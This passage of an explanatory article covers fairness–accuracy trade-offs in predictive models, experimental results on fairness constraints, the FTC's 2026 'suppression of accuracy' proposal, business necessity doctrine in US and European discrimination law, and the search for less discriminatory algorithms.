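| Equal selection, no loss | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 80% | Much better predictions |
| Equal selection, best case | 600 | 600 | 1.00 | 90% | Knowing who will repay |

The fourth row is the most relevant to a real dispute. A model could match Model 2's accuracy and pass the four-fifths rule if it approved 450 good and 100 bad borrowers in A, and 350 good and 100 bad ones in B. If the lender used Model 2's score to approve the same number of people in each group, it would approve 440 good borrowers in A and 335 in B. The alternative model therefore has to approve 25 more good borrowers among 2,000 applicants, which an extra source of data might well make possible. Equal selection at the same accuracy would require 50 more. Only a search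 of the lender's own data could show whether the lender could build either model.

Laufer and colleagues' theorem rebuts only the defence that no alternative could possibly exist. They say it does not guarantee that such models are always available or easy to find. They add that the mathematical limit matters only at extremely high accuracy, which is true for the lender but not in general. With equal selection rates, the highest possible share of correct decisions is 100% minus the gap in base rates times the smaller group's share of applicants. If group B made up only a tenth of the lender's applicants, the limit would be 98%. But in Bell and colleagues' diabetes data, the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men. With equal numbers of each, the limit would be 77.5%, and an ordinary medical test might easily be more accurate.

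The four-fifths rule is much less demanding than exact equality. With perfect knowledge of every outcome, the lender could reach 96% accuracy with an impact ratio of 0.8. The 95% accurate model from the previous section failed, with a ratio of 0.69, because it also had equal error rates. Without equal error rates, the theorem does not rule out an equally accurate model that passes, although very few such models are likely to exist.

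### What happened in experiments

In studies with real data, reducing a disparity lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers equalized and how they measured accuracy.

*Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2021) reported some of the most encouraging results. It covered problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety in which an agency can help only a limited number of people. For each problem, Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs so that people who needed help had the same chance of getting it in every group. This greatly reduced the disparities, with a negligible fall in the share of selected people who needed help. But they equalized only true positive rates, and equalized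 odds also requires equal false positive rates. Selection rates could also still differ between groups, so a model adjusted in this way could fail the four-fifths rule.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a method that aims directly at equal selection rates. It leaves the trained model unchanged and chooses a separate cutoff for each group. The study applied it to data from eight areas, including criminal justice, lending, health and education, using up to three types of model in each. Narla could calculate the loss of accuracy in five of the eight areas.

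| Data and type of model | Gap in selection rates before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, logistic regression | 32.9 points | 1.0 | 14.8 points |
| Law school, gradient boosting | 34.2 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Law school, random forest | 33.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Maths grades, gradient boosting | 23.7 | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Maths grades, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 | 7.6 |
| US incomes, gradient boosting | 30.2 | 7.8 | 3.5 or less |
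| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 36.1 | 20.0 | None |

The last two rows count only groups with at least 30 people in the test data. With smaller groups included, the results for COMPAS depended on seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant.

The three law school models achieved nearly the same reduction in disparity, but two of them lost about fifteen times as much accuracy as the third. This suggests that the loss depends heavily on the model and the method, not just on the size of the disparity. In the maths data, the random forest lost accuracy and ended up with a larger gap. Narla traced this to choosing the cutoffs on the records used to train the model. With cutoffs chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

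The losses in the table come partly from a change in what the models were tuned for, not only from the fairness adjustment. The original models used a standard cutoff, while the adjusted ones were tuned for the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among people who have the outcome and the accuracy among those who do not. Raising balanced accuracy can lower overall accuracy. If 90% of students pass an exam, predicting that everyone passes is 90% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would have required a further comparison, which the study did not include.

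In the study's consumer loan data, the gradient boosting model originally predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that rejected everyone predicted to default would have turned away ten times as many people as before the adjustment.

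Narla also found that the method can widen a disparity that is already small. It did so in three of the four cases that started below five points. It narrowed the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points, or 13 of 14 without the very small groups. A developer should therefore measure the disparity before trying to correct it.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that a model can be made fairer without losing anything that matters. They trained models on COMPAS data, with and without fairness constraints, and checked the predictions against records of who reoffended within two years. They compared each constraint with its own unconstrained model. The percentages below come from their counts for 621 Black defendants and 623 other defendants.

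| | No constraint | Demographic parity | No constraint | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants rated low risk | 65% | 98% | 52% | 75% |
| Others rated low risk | 87% | 99% | 78% | 90% |
| Accuracy for Black defendants | 73% | 59% | 75% | 74% |
| Accuracy for others | 76% | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Reoffended but rated low risk | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Did not reoffend but rated high risk | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |

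Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's two sets of results differ considerably, although the paper describes them as equivalent. The demographic parity model rates almost everyone low risk and identifies only 20 of the 441 people who went on to reoffend, so it is close to useless as a predictor. The equalized odds model greatly reduces the disparity, raising the impact ratio for low-risk ratings from 0.67 to 0.83, and loses less than one percentage point of overall accuracy. It does not fully equalize the error rates, however.

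Even then, accuracy held up only because one kind of mistake replaced another. The equalized odds model wrongly rated 102 fewer people as high risk, but wrongly rated 110 more as low risk. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to detain someone who would not reoffend compared with releasing someone who would. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think the extra low-risk ratings are desirable because the records show arrests, and police arrest Black people disproportionately. That argument is about which outcome to predict, not whether a constraint makes predictions of the recorded outcome worse.

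They also summarize a 2023 study of American mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, in which a fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants rose by 6%. Accuracy fell by about three points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. But the model was trained on lenders' past decisions, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those decisions. If the lenders had wrongly rejected creditworthy Black applicants, a model that correctly approved them would have scored as less accurate. The study therefore cannot show what the constraint would have cost a bank in defaults.

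### The FTC and "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy that treats the supposed conflict between fairness and accuracy as a basis for claims of consumer deception. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act to companies that market AI. The commission voted 2–0 to publish the proposal after an executive order in December 2025 told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models".

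Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that companies present AI systems as giving accurate and objective answers, and consumers reasonably expect this. A company that deliberately steers its system towards a different, undisclosed goal may therefore deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology do not raise the same concern. A company can protect itself by disclosing the goal prominently enough to change what consumers expect.

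The main example is Colorado's AI law. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC warns in its proposal that the law may pressure companies to suppress accuracy to avoid liability for disparate impact. The FTC (2026) says such a law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal scheme, meaning federal law would override it.

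Most published replies from advocacy groups were hostile. The privacy research group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a state law cannot be deceptive and that breaking one is more likely to mislead consumers. EPIC also notes that Congress has considered blocking state AI laws and declined, and argues that an agency cannot block them with a policy statement. Noble and Tsukayama, writing for the digital rights group EFF in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

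The ACLU (2026) addressed accuracy most directly. It disputed the proposal's claim that Colorado's law may force models to "produce false results" to avoid a differential impact, calling this a false dichotomy. It cited a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. It added that consumers may reasonably expect an AI tool to comply with discrimination law.

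Lawyers for companies had doubts too. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Some other commenters were more sympathetic to the FTC's general aim. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) describes the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue.

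The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final statement would have limited force, because policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance (BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026). A court would have to decide whether Section 5 overrides a state's discrimination law.

The FTC's premise is right about some ways of reducing a disparity. A developer that moved the lender from Model 2 to Model 1 would supply a less accurate product, and a lender that had paid for the best available predictions could reasonably complain if it wasn't told. The COMPAS model with demographic parity is a more extreme case. But the premise fails when a developer picks the model with the smaller disparity from two equally accurate ones, since neither model's results are more false than the other's. The ACLU goes too far in suggesting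 that civil rights laws make AI outputs more accurate. They may do so when a search for discrimination uncovers a bad predictor, but accuracy clearly fell in several of the experiments above.

The premise also rests on a confusion between predictions and decisions. If a bank lowers its cutoff for a loan, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying still has a 60% chance and a score of 60%. An approval is the bank's own choice about whom to lend to, so it cannot be true or false as a prediction can, and the bank can hardly be deceived about it.

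The FTC's theory fits best where a developer alters scores without telling the bank, and Pleiss and colleagues' method is the clearest example. A developer using it would give some applicants a score of 60% while knowing that its best estimate was 80%. The bank could not detect the change by testing calibration, because the altered scores would pass. Under the FTC's approach, disclosure would solve that problem. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to check that their public claims about accuracy match what their models optimize, and to document any competing objectives. A developer that does this can reduce a disparity without misleading its customers, even if the model becomes less accurate.

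## When does business necessity justify a disparity?

A practice that causes a disparity is lawful if it serves a genuine need and the plaintiff cannot identify a less discriminatory way to meet it. A firm that uses a predictive model will usually offer the model's accuracy as evidence of that need. This evidence can be strong only if the model predicts something the job or the loan requires. Developers choose what a model predicts, and it can be accurate and well calibrated for the wrong target.

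### American employment law since *Griggs*

Before 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at one of its North Carolina plants only in the labour department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in any other department. It then required new employees in the other departments to have a high school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

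In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court held that an employer must show a "manifest relationship" between a requirement and the job. Duke Power could not show one. The opinion says the company adopted both requirements "without meaningful study" of their relationship to job performance (Teaching American History, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*). The Court left unclear how strict the test was. "Business necessity" suggests something the employer cannot do without, but elsewhere the Court required only that a practice be related to job performance.

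*Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975) showed how hard it could be to prove business necessity. A paper mill that used aptitude tests hired a psychologist shortly before trial to compare its workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. The study found some statistically significant correlations, but the Supreme Court rejected it for four reasons. The correlations appeared for some groups of jobs and not others. The supervisors had rated workers by a vague standard that each could read differently. Many workers in the study held senior jobs, while the mill used the tests to fill junior ones. And the study covered experienced white workers, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. In machine learning terms, these problems were unstable results, noisy labels, the wrong target and unrepresentative training data.

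Later decisions varied in how strictly they defined business necessity. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Court wrote that a practice must be necessary to safe and efficient job performance. Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer*, it accepted a rule that significantly served the employer's goals even if those goals did not require it.

*Wards Cove* (1989) adopted the more lenient version. A practice had to serve legitimate goals in a significant way but did not have to be essential. The Court feared that almost no employer could meet a stricter standard, and that employers would adopt quotas to avoid lawsuits. It also required the employer only to produce evidence of a justification, leaving the plaintiff to persuade the court that the justification failed. This change matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If a validation study is too small to be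 conclusive, the employer wins under *Wards Cove* but loses under *Griggs*.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed that part of the decision, so the employer must again persuade the court. But Congress did not settle how strict the test is. It said it was restoring the concepts in *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but those decisions had disagreed with one another. When the EEOC requested the June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, it noted that Title VII defines neither "job related" nor "consistent with business necessity". The office wants courts to presume that job requirements are job-related, which would undo much of what Congress did in 1991.

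Lower courts have had to fill the gap. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court considered a rule that applicants for Philadelphia's transit police must run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, a test most women failed. The court held that the cutoff itself had to reflect the minimum needed to do the job, and that it wasn't enough for fitter officers to be better officers. The transit authority later won with better evidence, which showed that 70% to 90% of people who passed the run could meet the standards for various police tasks, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed. The hypothetical lender's Model 2 separates people about as well, since everyone it approves has an 80% chance of repaying and everyone it rejects has a 10% or 30% chance.

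### Housing and credit

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that defendants in housing cases must have leeway to explain the valid interest a policy serves, and compared this to business necessity. It added that the Fair Housing Act is not meant to make housing authorities "reorder their priorities", as *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* notes. A 2013 federal regulation was stricter, requiring the defendant to prove, with evidence that was not hypothetical or speculative, that the practice was necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest. Because judges no longer have to defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, a mortgage lender cannot be sure which standard a court will apply.

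In other lending, the effects test that the CFPB removed in 2026 allowed a practice that met a "legitimate business need" if the creditor could not reasonably meet that need equally well with a smaller disparity. The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income requirement, which might exclude more women and minority applicants but was probably lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for the amount of credit involved.

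Lenders can often state their need more precisely than employers can, because they can calculate the most profitable cutoff from what they lose on a default and earn on a repaid loan. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, that cutoff is a 75% chance of repayment. A cutoff of 90% would turn away profitable customers, so the lender would need another reason for it, such as a shortage of money to lend.

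### Proportionality in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, the defendant must prove that a practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The standard for employers comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), in which a German department store had excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The Court of Justice held that such a policy must meet a real business need and be suitable and necessary for meeting it.

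In *CHEZ*, a case about electricity meters, the court also held that a practice can fail even if no gentler method would work, because the harm may be out of proportion to the benefit. The company said it had mounted the meters high up to prevent tampering, and the court accepted this as a legitimate aim. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but indicated that the practice seemed excessive because it stigmatized a whole district and kept residents from reading their own meters.

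Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act similarly requires "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". British courts do not accept saving money alone as a legitimate aim.

American law has no equivalent of this final weighing. Suppose adding one data source to a credit model raises the lender's profit by 1% and cuts approvals in group B by a fifth. If the lender proves the need and the plaintiff has no equally effective alternative, the lender should win in an American court. A European judge could accept all of the lender's evidence and still decide that a 1% gain does not justify the harm.

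| Source of the standard | Who must persuade the court | How strong the need must be |
|---|---|---|
| *Griggs* (1971) | Employer | Manifest relationship to the job |
| *Albemarle* (1975) | Employer | Validity demonstrated by professionally accepted methods |
| *Wards Cove* (1989) | Plaintiff | Serves legitimate goals significantly; need not be essential |
| Civil Rights Act of 1991 | Employer | Job-related and consistent with business necessity, both undefined |
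| *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | Not clearly settled | A valid interest |
| Federal credit rules until July 2026 | Creditor, in the agencies' view | Legitimate business need |
| EU directives and UK Equality Act | Defendant | Legitimate aim; suitable, necessary and proportionate means |

### Validating a machine-learned model

An employer without any validation evidence is in a weak position to justify a disparity. Burrows cites Stan Koch and Sons, a trucking company that rejected women as drivers because of a test it could not connect to the job. Many of the women had already done this kind of work successfully. The company paid $500,000 in 2021 to settle the EEOC's lawsuit.

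Of the three kinds of evidence in the Uniform Guidelines, criterion-related validity is closest to what developers already do, since it compares scores with later performance. The Guidelines recommend cross-validation, in which the developer tests a model on data not used to build it. But good results on such data are not enough, because the employer also has to show that the outcome represents important work behaviour, check supervisors' ratings for bias, and use a sample that resembles the people who normally apply. A model trained on current employees may fail the last requirement, because the employer never observed how rejected applicants would have performed.

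Content validity depends on how closely a test resembles the work. An employer hiring programmers could use a model to grade a realistic coding exercise if the exercise covers important parts of the job and the grades reflect the quality of the code. The employer could not use content validity to justify a model that infers personality from a video interview, because the Guidelines exclude this method for traits such as intelligence, aptitude and personality.

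For a trait such as conscientiousness, the employer would need evidence of construct validity. It must show that the model's score measures conscientiousness and that more conscientious people do important parts of the job better. The second step normally requires a criterion-related study, so this method takes more work than such a study alone. It is also a poor fit for a model that combines hundreds of inputs to predict how long someone will stay in the job, since such a model may not measure any trait the employer could name.

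The Justice Department's opinion calls this validation process "incomprehensible" and says it goes far beyond what Title VII requires, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Guidelines are hard to follow, but rescinding them would not overrule *Albemarle*, in which the Supreme Court found fault with the mill's study. But that decision relied partly on earlier EEOC guidelines, so a future court might give it less weight. The federal personnel office's hiring rules no longer refer to the Guidelines, but the office still tells agencies to use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports.

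### Is predictive accuracy enough?

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the business necessity defence might be far too easy to establish for machine learning models. An employer can defend a test with data showing that it predicts important elements of job performance, and machine learning is designed to find predictive patterns. Almost any model that successfully predicts a job-related target would therefore pass.

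Large datasets make the worry more serious. Under the Guidelines, a test is generally considered related to performance if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. That takes a correlation of about 0.20 with 100 workers but only about 0.006 with 100,000, which is too weak to be useful in practice. The drafters anticipated this problem in 1978 and called for close review of a test that has a low correlation in a large study and a large adverse impact. They set no minimum correlation, so a court would have to decide how much predictive power is enough.

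In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim argued that accepting a correlation as proof of business necessity would make the test circular, since a machine-learned model consists of correlations. On her reading of Title VII, an employer should have to show that problems in the data or in the model's construction are not biasing the results. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich went further in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), written as the opinion of an imaginary court. They argued that an employer must explain why its model's scores are related to job performance.

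Kim's proposal seems more workable. Developers can document where data came from and test for known biases, but they often cannot explain why a pattern predicts performance, even when it does so reliably. A strict duty to explain could push employers back to interviews, which may predict performance less well and produce larger disparities. It would still be reasonable to demand an explanation for an input with no obvious connection to the job.

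*Albemarle* also partly answers Barocas and Selbst, since the mill lost despite showing some significant correlations. There is still little case law on machine-learned models, so nobody can say how closely judges will examine the data behind them.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from a commercial healthcare algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

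The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score was reasonably well calibrated for cost. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among equally sick patients, Black patients had cost about $1,800 less per year, partly because they had worse access to care.

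The researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 27% under the chronic-conditions model.

This study shows how the choice of target could defeat a business necessity defence if the algorithm were challenged in court. If the programme exists to help the sickest patients, accurate cost predictions do not prove that the algorithm serves that purpose. An operator could reply that the aim is to save money, which would make cost a more suitable target. An American court might accept that aim, but a British court would want more than savings. An employer or hospital should therefore write down what a model is for before choosing what it predicts, because a purpose invented during a lawsuit will be less convincing.

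A short calculation explains how a score can be calibrated to a biased label. Suppose an employer trains a model to predict good ratings from supervisors. In each group, a share a of good workers get a good rating, and no bad workers do. If the score is calibrated to the ratings, and a is the same at every score, then among people who score r,

r = a × q, so q = r/a

where q is the share who really are good workers. If supervisors recognize every good worker in group A but only 80% of those in group B, a score of 60% means a 60% chance of being a good worker in A and a 75% chance in B. With a cutoff of 70%, the employer would reject everyone in B who scored 60%, although they are better prospects than the cutoff requires. An auditor who compared the scores with the ratings would find perfect calibration.

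Improving the model's accuracy cannot fix this, because a more accurate model would reproduce the supervisors' mistakes more closely. Equalized odds and predictive parity have the same problem, since they also depend on the recorded outcome. Zehlike and colleagues limit the intended uses of their fairness algorithm for this reason. A lender's repayment records are usually more reliable than supervisors' ratings, but a model trained on past loan approvals, like the one in the mortgage study, would have the same problem.

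### Dividing a disparity into job-related and other paths

A validation study shows whether a whole score predicts performance, but not which of the model's inputs cause the disparity. Some researchers therefore try to divide a disparity according to its causes. In Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, the effect of a protected trait on a hiring model's score has three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

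The qualifications are education and years of experience. The proxies are a person's name and US state, which can reveal sex or race. The table illustrates the calculation with an invented example. Each row gives the average score a model would assign for a different combination of sex, qualifications and proxies.

| Sex | Qualifications as for | Name and state as for | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
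| Female | Women | Women | 60 |
| Male | Women | Women | 61 |
| Male | Men | Women | 64 |
| Male | Women | Men | 63 |
| Male | Men | Men | 65 |

The total effect of being male is five points. One point is direct, because the score rises from 60 to 61 when only sex changes. Switching to men's qualifications adds three points if the names and states are still women's (64 − 61), but two if they are already men's (65 − 63). Yu and colleagues average the two results, which gives 2.5 points for qualifications. The same method gives 1.5 points for the proxies, names and states.

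No real applicant corresponds to the mixed rows, so the researchers had to estimate those averages. They used American survey data to build 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, with education, experience and location varying by sex, race and age roughly as they do in the population. They had language models score each résumé from 0 to 100 on how well it fit a job. Some models read the résumés as text, and others read them as images, with or without a photo. Combining the occupations, formats, models and two protected traits gave 120 cases.

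The researchers counted how often each of five patterns occurred.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state the trait or include a photo | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

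In eight of 20 comparisons, adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect. In the six cases with cancelling effects, auditors who look only at the overall gap could miss a direct effect. For example, the model might favour men directly while women's better qualifications offset that advantage.

The 49 direct effects are harder to interpret. If a résumé has no photo and does not mention sex, a model can learn an applicant's sex only from other details, such as the name, so the effect should count as a proxy effect. The researchers grouped variables with many categories to make their estimates more stable, and some of the information lost in the grouping may have been counted in the direct effect. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their method recovers a known bias. They also measured scores, not selection decisions, so the results don't show whether any model would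 fail the four-fifths rule.

The division into paths also depends on a legal judgment that the method cannot make. The study counts education as job-related, but *Griggs* struck down a diploma requirement because the employer could not connect it to the work. The study also treats an effect through names or addresses as impermissible under Title VII, which is probably right for names but too broad for addresses, because a fire department might have a good reason to prefer people who live near the station. Yu and colleagues say that deciding which paths are fair is a normative question and that their categories are only one option.

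In a lawsuit, a judge or jury would hear evidence about the particular job and decide whether business necessity justifies the disparity. An employer could not justify a disparity just by listing its cause under "qualifications". Causal methods are therefore most useful for showing which inputs the employer needs to validate.

### What the defence does to the impossibility results

The law does not require demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all at once, so the impossibility theorems do not prevent firms from complying. Because firms can justify a disparity by business necessity, unequal selection rates are a reason for scrutiny but not in themselves a violation, and no discrimination statute requires equal error rates. The lender could therefore lawfully use its highly accurate model in the United States, despite an impact ratio of 0.69, as long as the need is genuine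 and nobody finds a less discriminatory alternative.

The law comes closest to requiring demographic parity when a firm has no evidence that its model works. Such a firm cannot defend a large gap in selection rates, so it has to narrow the gap, validate the model or stop using it. This may most affect small employers with too few hires for a validation study.

The defence can also excuse a larger disparity than the theorems make unavoidable. In Thorndike's example, the ratio of the groups' base rates was 0.62, but the test was so imprecise that its impact ratio was only 0.32. Yet the test's correlation of 0.5 with job performance would be strong evidence of validity, so an American employer could probably defend the whole disparity unless the plaintiff found a better test.

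Biased labels can make accuracy and equal selection rates seem to conflict when they don't. Suppose 60% of the people in each group are good workers, but supervisors recognize all of the good workers in group A and only two-thirds of those in group B. The recorded base rates would be 60% and 40%, the same as the lender's, and the theorems would seem to rule out an accurate model with equal selection rates. But the actual base rates are equal, so there is no conflict. An employer that blames a disparity on unequal base rates should therefore first have to show that its records measure performance equally well in both groups.

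## How far must a developer search for a less discriminatory model?

No American statute expressly requires a developer to search for a less discriminatory model before deploying one. But a plaintiff who finds such a model can defeat the business necessity defence, so a developer that has not searched takes a risk it cannot measure. A basic search takes little work. In experiments with small datasets, after a developer had retrained a model about 60 times, the expected gain from each further attempt was almost zero. No court or agency has specified how much accuracy a firm must give up for a smaller disparity.

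### How good the alternative has to be

At the third step of a disparate impact case, the plaintiff has to produce a less discriminatory alternative. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a report by Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the lender Upstart, collects the phrases that courts and agencies have used to describe how well the alternative must work. Its sources include a 2013 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and procedures for federal bank examiners.

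| Source | How well the alternative must serve the firm's need |
|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (1978) | "Substantially equally valid" |
| *Wards Cove* (1989) | Equally effectively |
| Bank examiners' procedures (2009) | Approximately equally effectively |
| HUD rule (2013) | It must serve the need; the rule does not say "equally" |
| Federal credit rules until July 2026 | Reasonably as well |

Some judges have read even the strictest phrase, "equally effective", loosely. In *Cureton v. NCAA* (1999), a trial court took it to mean comparable rather than identical, although a higher court reversed the decision on other grounds. In *MacPherson v. University of Montevallo* (1991), a federal appeals court held that an alternative must at least be economically feasible, but did not decide whether a more expensive one could qualify. In 2022, Relman Colfax knew of no decision about two predictive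 models with slightly different accuracy.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two positions HUD has taken on cost. In a 2020 rule that a court blocked before it took effect, HUD said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" or other material burdens. It said in 2023 that a less discriminatory alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more. The 2023 statement predates the executive order that told agencies to deprioritize discriminatory-effects cases, so it is a poor guide to how HUD would treat a lender now. A judge in a private lawsuit would not have to defer to either statement.

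Both statements concern the cost of adopting an alternative. Hays and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how much a firm should spend looking for one.

In the European Union and Britain, the defendant must prove necessity, so a firm that never considered another model starts with a weaker case than it would in the United States.

### The case for searching before deployment

Emily Black, Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that the firm, not the plaintiff, should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. Their argument starts from model multiplicity, which a firm can use because it controls training. A rejected applicant would need the lender's data, an expert's help and enough time in litigation to use both.

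In 2023 the head of fair lending at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau agreed, describing rigorous searches as a critical part of compliance. But the bureau's staff had stated this expectation only orally. *Statement on Obligation to Search for and Implement Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), from Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America, urged the bureau to put it in writing. Instead, the bureau removed the effects test from its rules in 2026.

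States may still act. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* describes a settlement with a student lender that, according to the state, had not tested its models for disparate impact. Because the case settled, it does not establish that a lender must test.

Critics of a duty to search have three main worries. Richard Pace complained on a financial services blog in 2022 that nobody had proposed any limit on the time and money a search could take. Black, Talia Gillis and Yasmine Hall warned in *D-Hacking* (2024) that a reduction in disparity on the training data may not carry over to new applicants, and that firms could manipulate the improvements they report. The third worry is that a search leaves a record of every model the firm rejected, and some legal scholars have suggested holding that record against the firm.

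Title VII also requires the plaintiff to demonstrate a less discriminatory alternative, so a judge could not easily hold an employer liable just for failing to search for one. The practical case for searching is stronger than the legal one, because a firm that has searched can explain why it chose its model.

### Why a plaintiff can always find a "better" model

Suppose an expert for a rejected borrower has the hypothetical lender's records on past borrowers, who have already repaid or defaulted, and on later applicants. The expert writes a rule that looks people up by name. It approves every past borrower who repaid, rejects every one who defaulted, and approves exactly half of the later applicants in each group. The rule is 100% accurate on the past borrowers and has no disparity among the later applicants. By those two measures it beats any model the lender could build, but it is useless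 for anyone not in the records.

Laufer and colleagues use a rule like this to show that measured accuracy and disparity alone cannot define a less discriminatory alternative. No court would accept a list of names, but some ordinary models are similar to one. For example, a nearest-neighbour model copies the outcome of the most similar past case, so it is perfectly accurate on its own training data.

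They therefore define an alternative by its projected performance. A court should be able to reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original model and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Developers normally base such projections on records they kept out of training, but a plaintiff's expert who has seen all the records has no unseen ones left to test a model on. Waiting for new applicants to repay or default could take years.

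The court then has to judge whether the plaintiff's model is likely to work on new people. If both models are the same type, such as decision trees of the same depth, the court can reasonably compare their measured results. It should be more suspicious if the plaintiff offers a large neural network to replace a simple formula, because a complex model can fit accidental patterns in old data.

Suppose the lender tests two models, finds them equally good and picks one at random. A year later, its records show that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think a court should judge the lender's past choice by what it could have known before deployment. They consider all the evidence relevant to which model it should use from now on, but they don't say how a court should reconcile these aims. Title VII's wording helps somewhat, because a plaintiff must show that the employer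 refused to adopt the alternative. An employer can hardly refuse a model it doesn't know about, but keeping the old model after learning of a better one looks much more like a refusal.

A smaller gap does not guarantee that anyone is better off. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, an earlier version of the same work, warns that an alternative defined only by business needs can harm consumers, including members of the disadvantaged group. The lender's lottery was a milder example, since it met the four-fifths rule without giving group B any more loans.

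### How hard is it to find the best model?

Suppose the lender's applicants fall into 50 types, based on income, debts and credit history, and the lender knows the true repayment rate of each. Approving a type changes the lender's profit and widens or narrows the approval gap. The lender wants to approve the set of types that gives the smallest gap while earning at least its current profit. There are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, or about a quadrillion.

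Laufer and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any set of approved applicant types improves on the current one is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof uses an older puzzle: given a list of positive and negative whole numbers, find some that add up to zero. For 7, 10, −3 and −4, the answer is 7, −3 and −4. They turn each positive number into a type of applicant found only in one group, and each negative number into a type found only in the other. The larger the number, ignoring its sign, the more people the type contains. Approvals are equal between the groups only if the numbers for the approved types add up to zero, so a fast method for finding alternatives would also solve the puzzle quickly.

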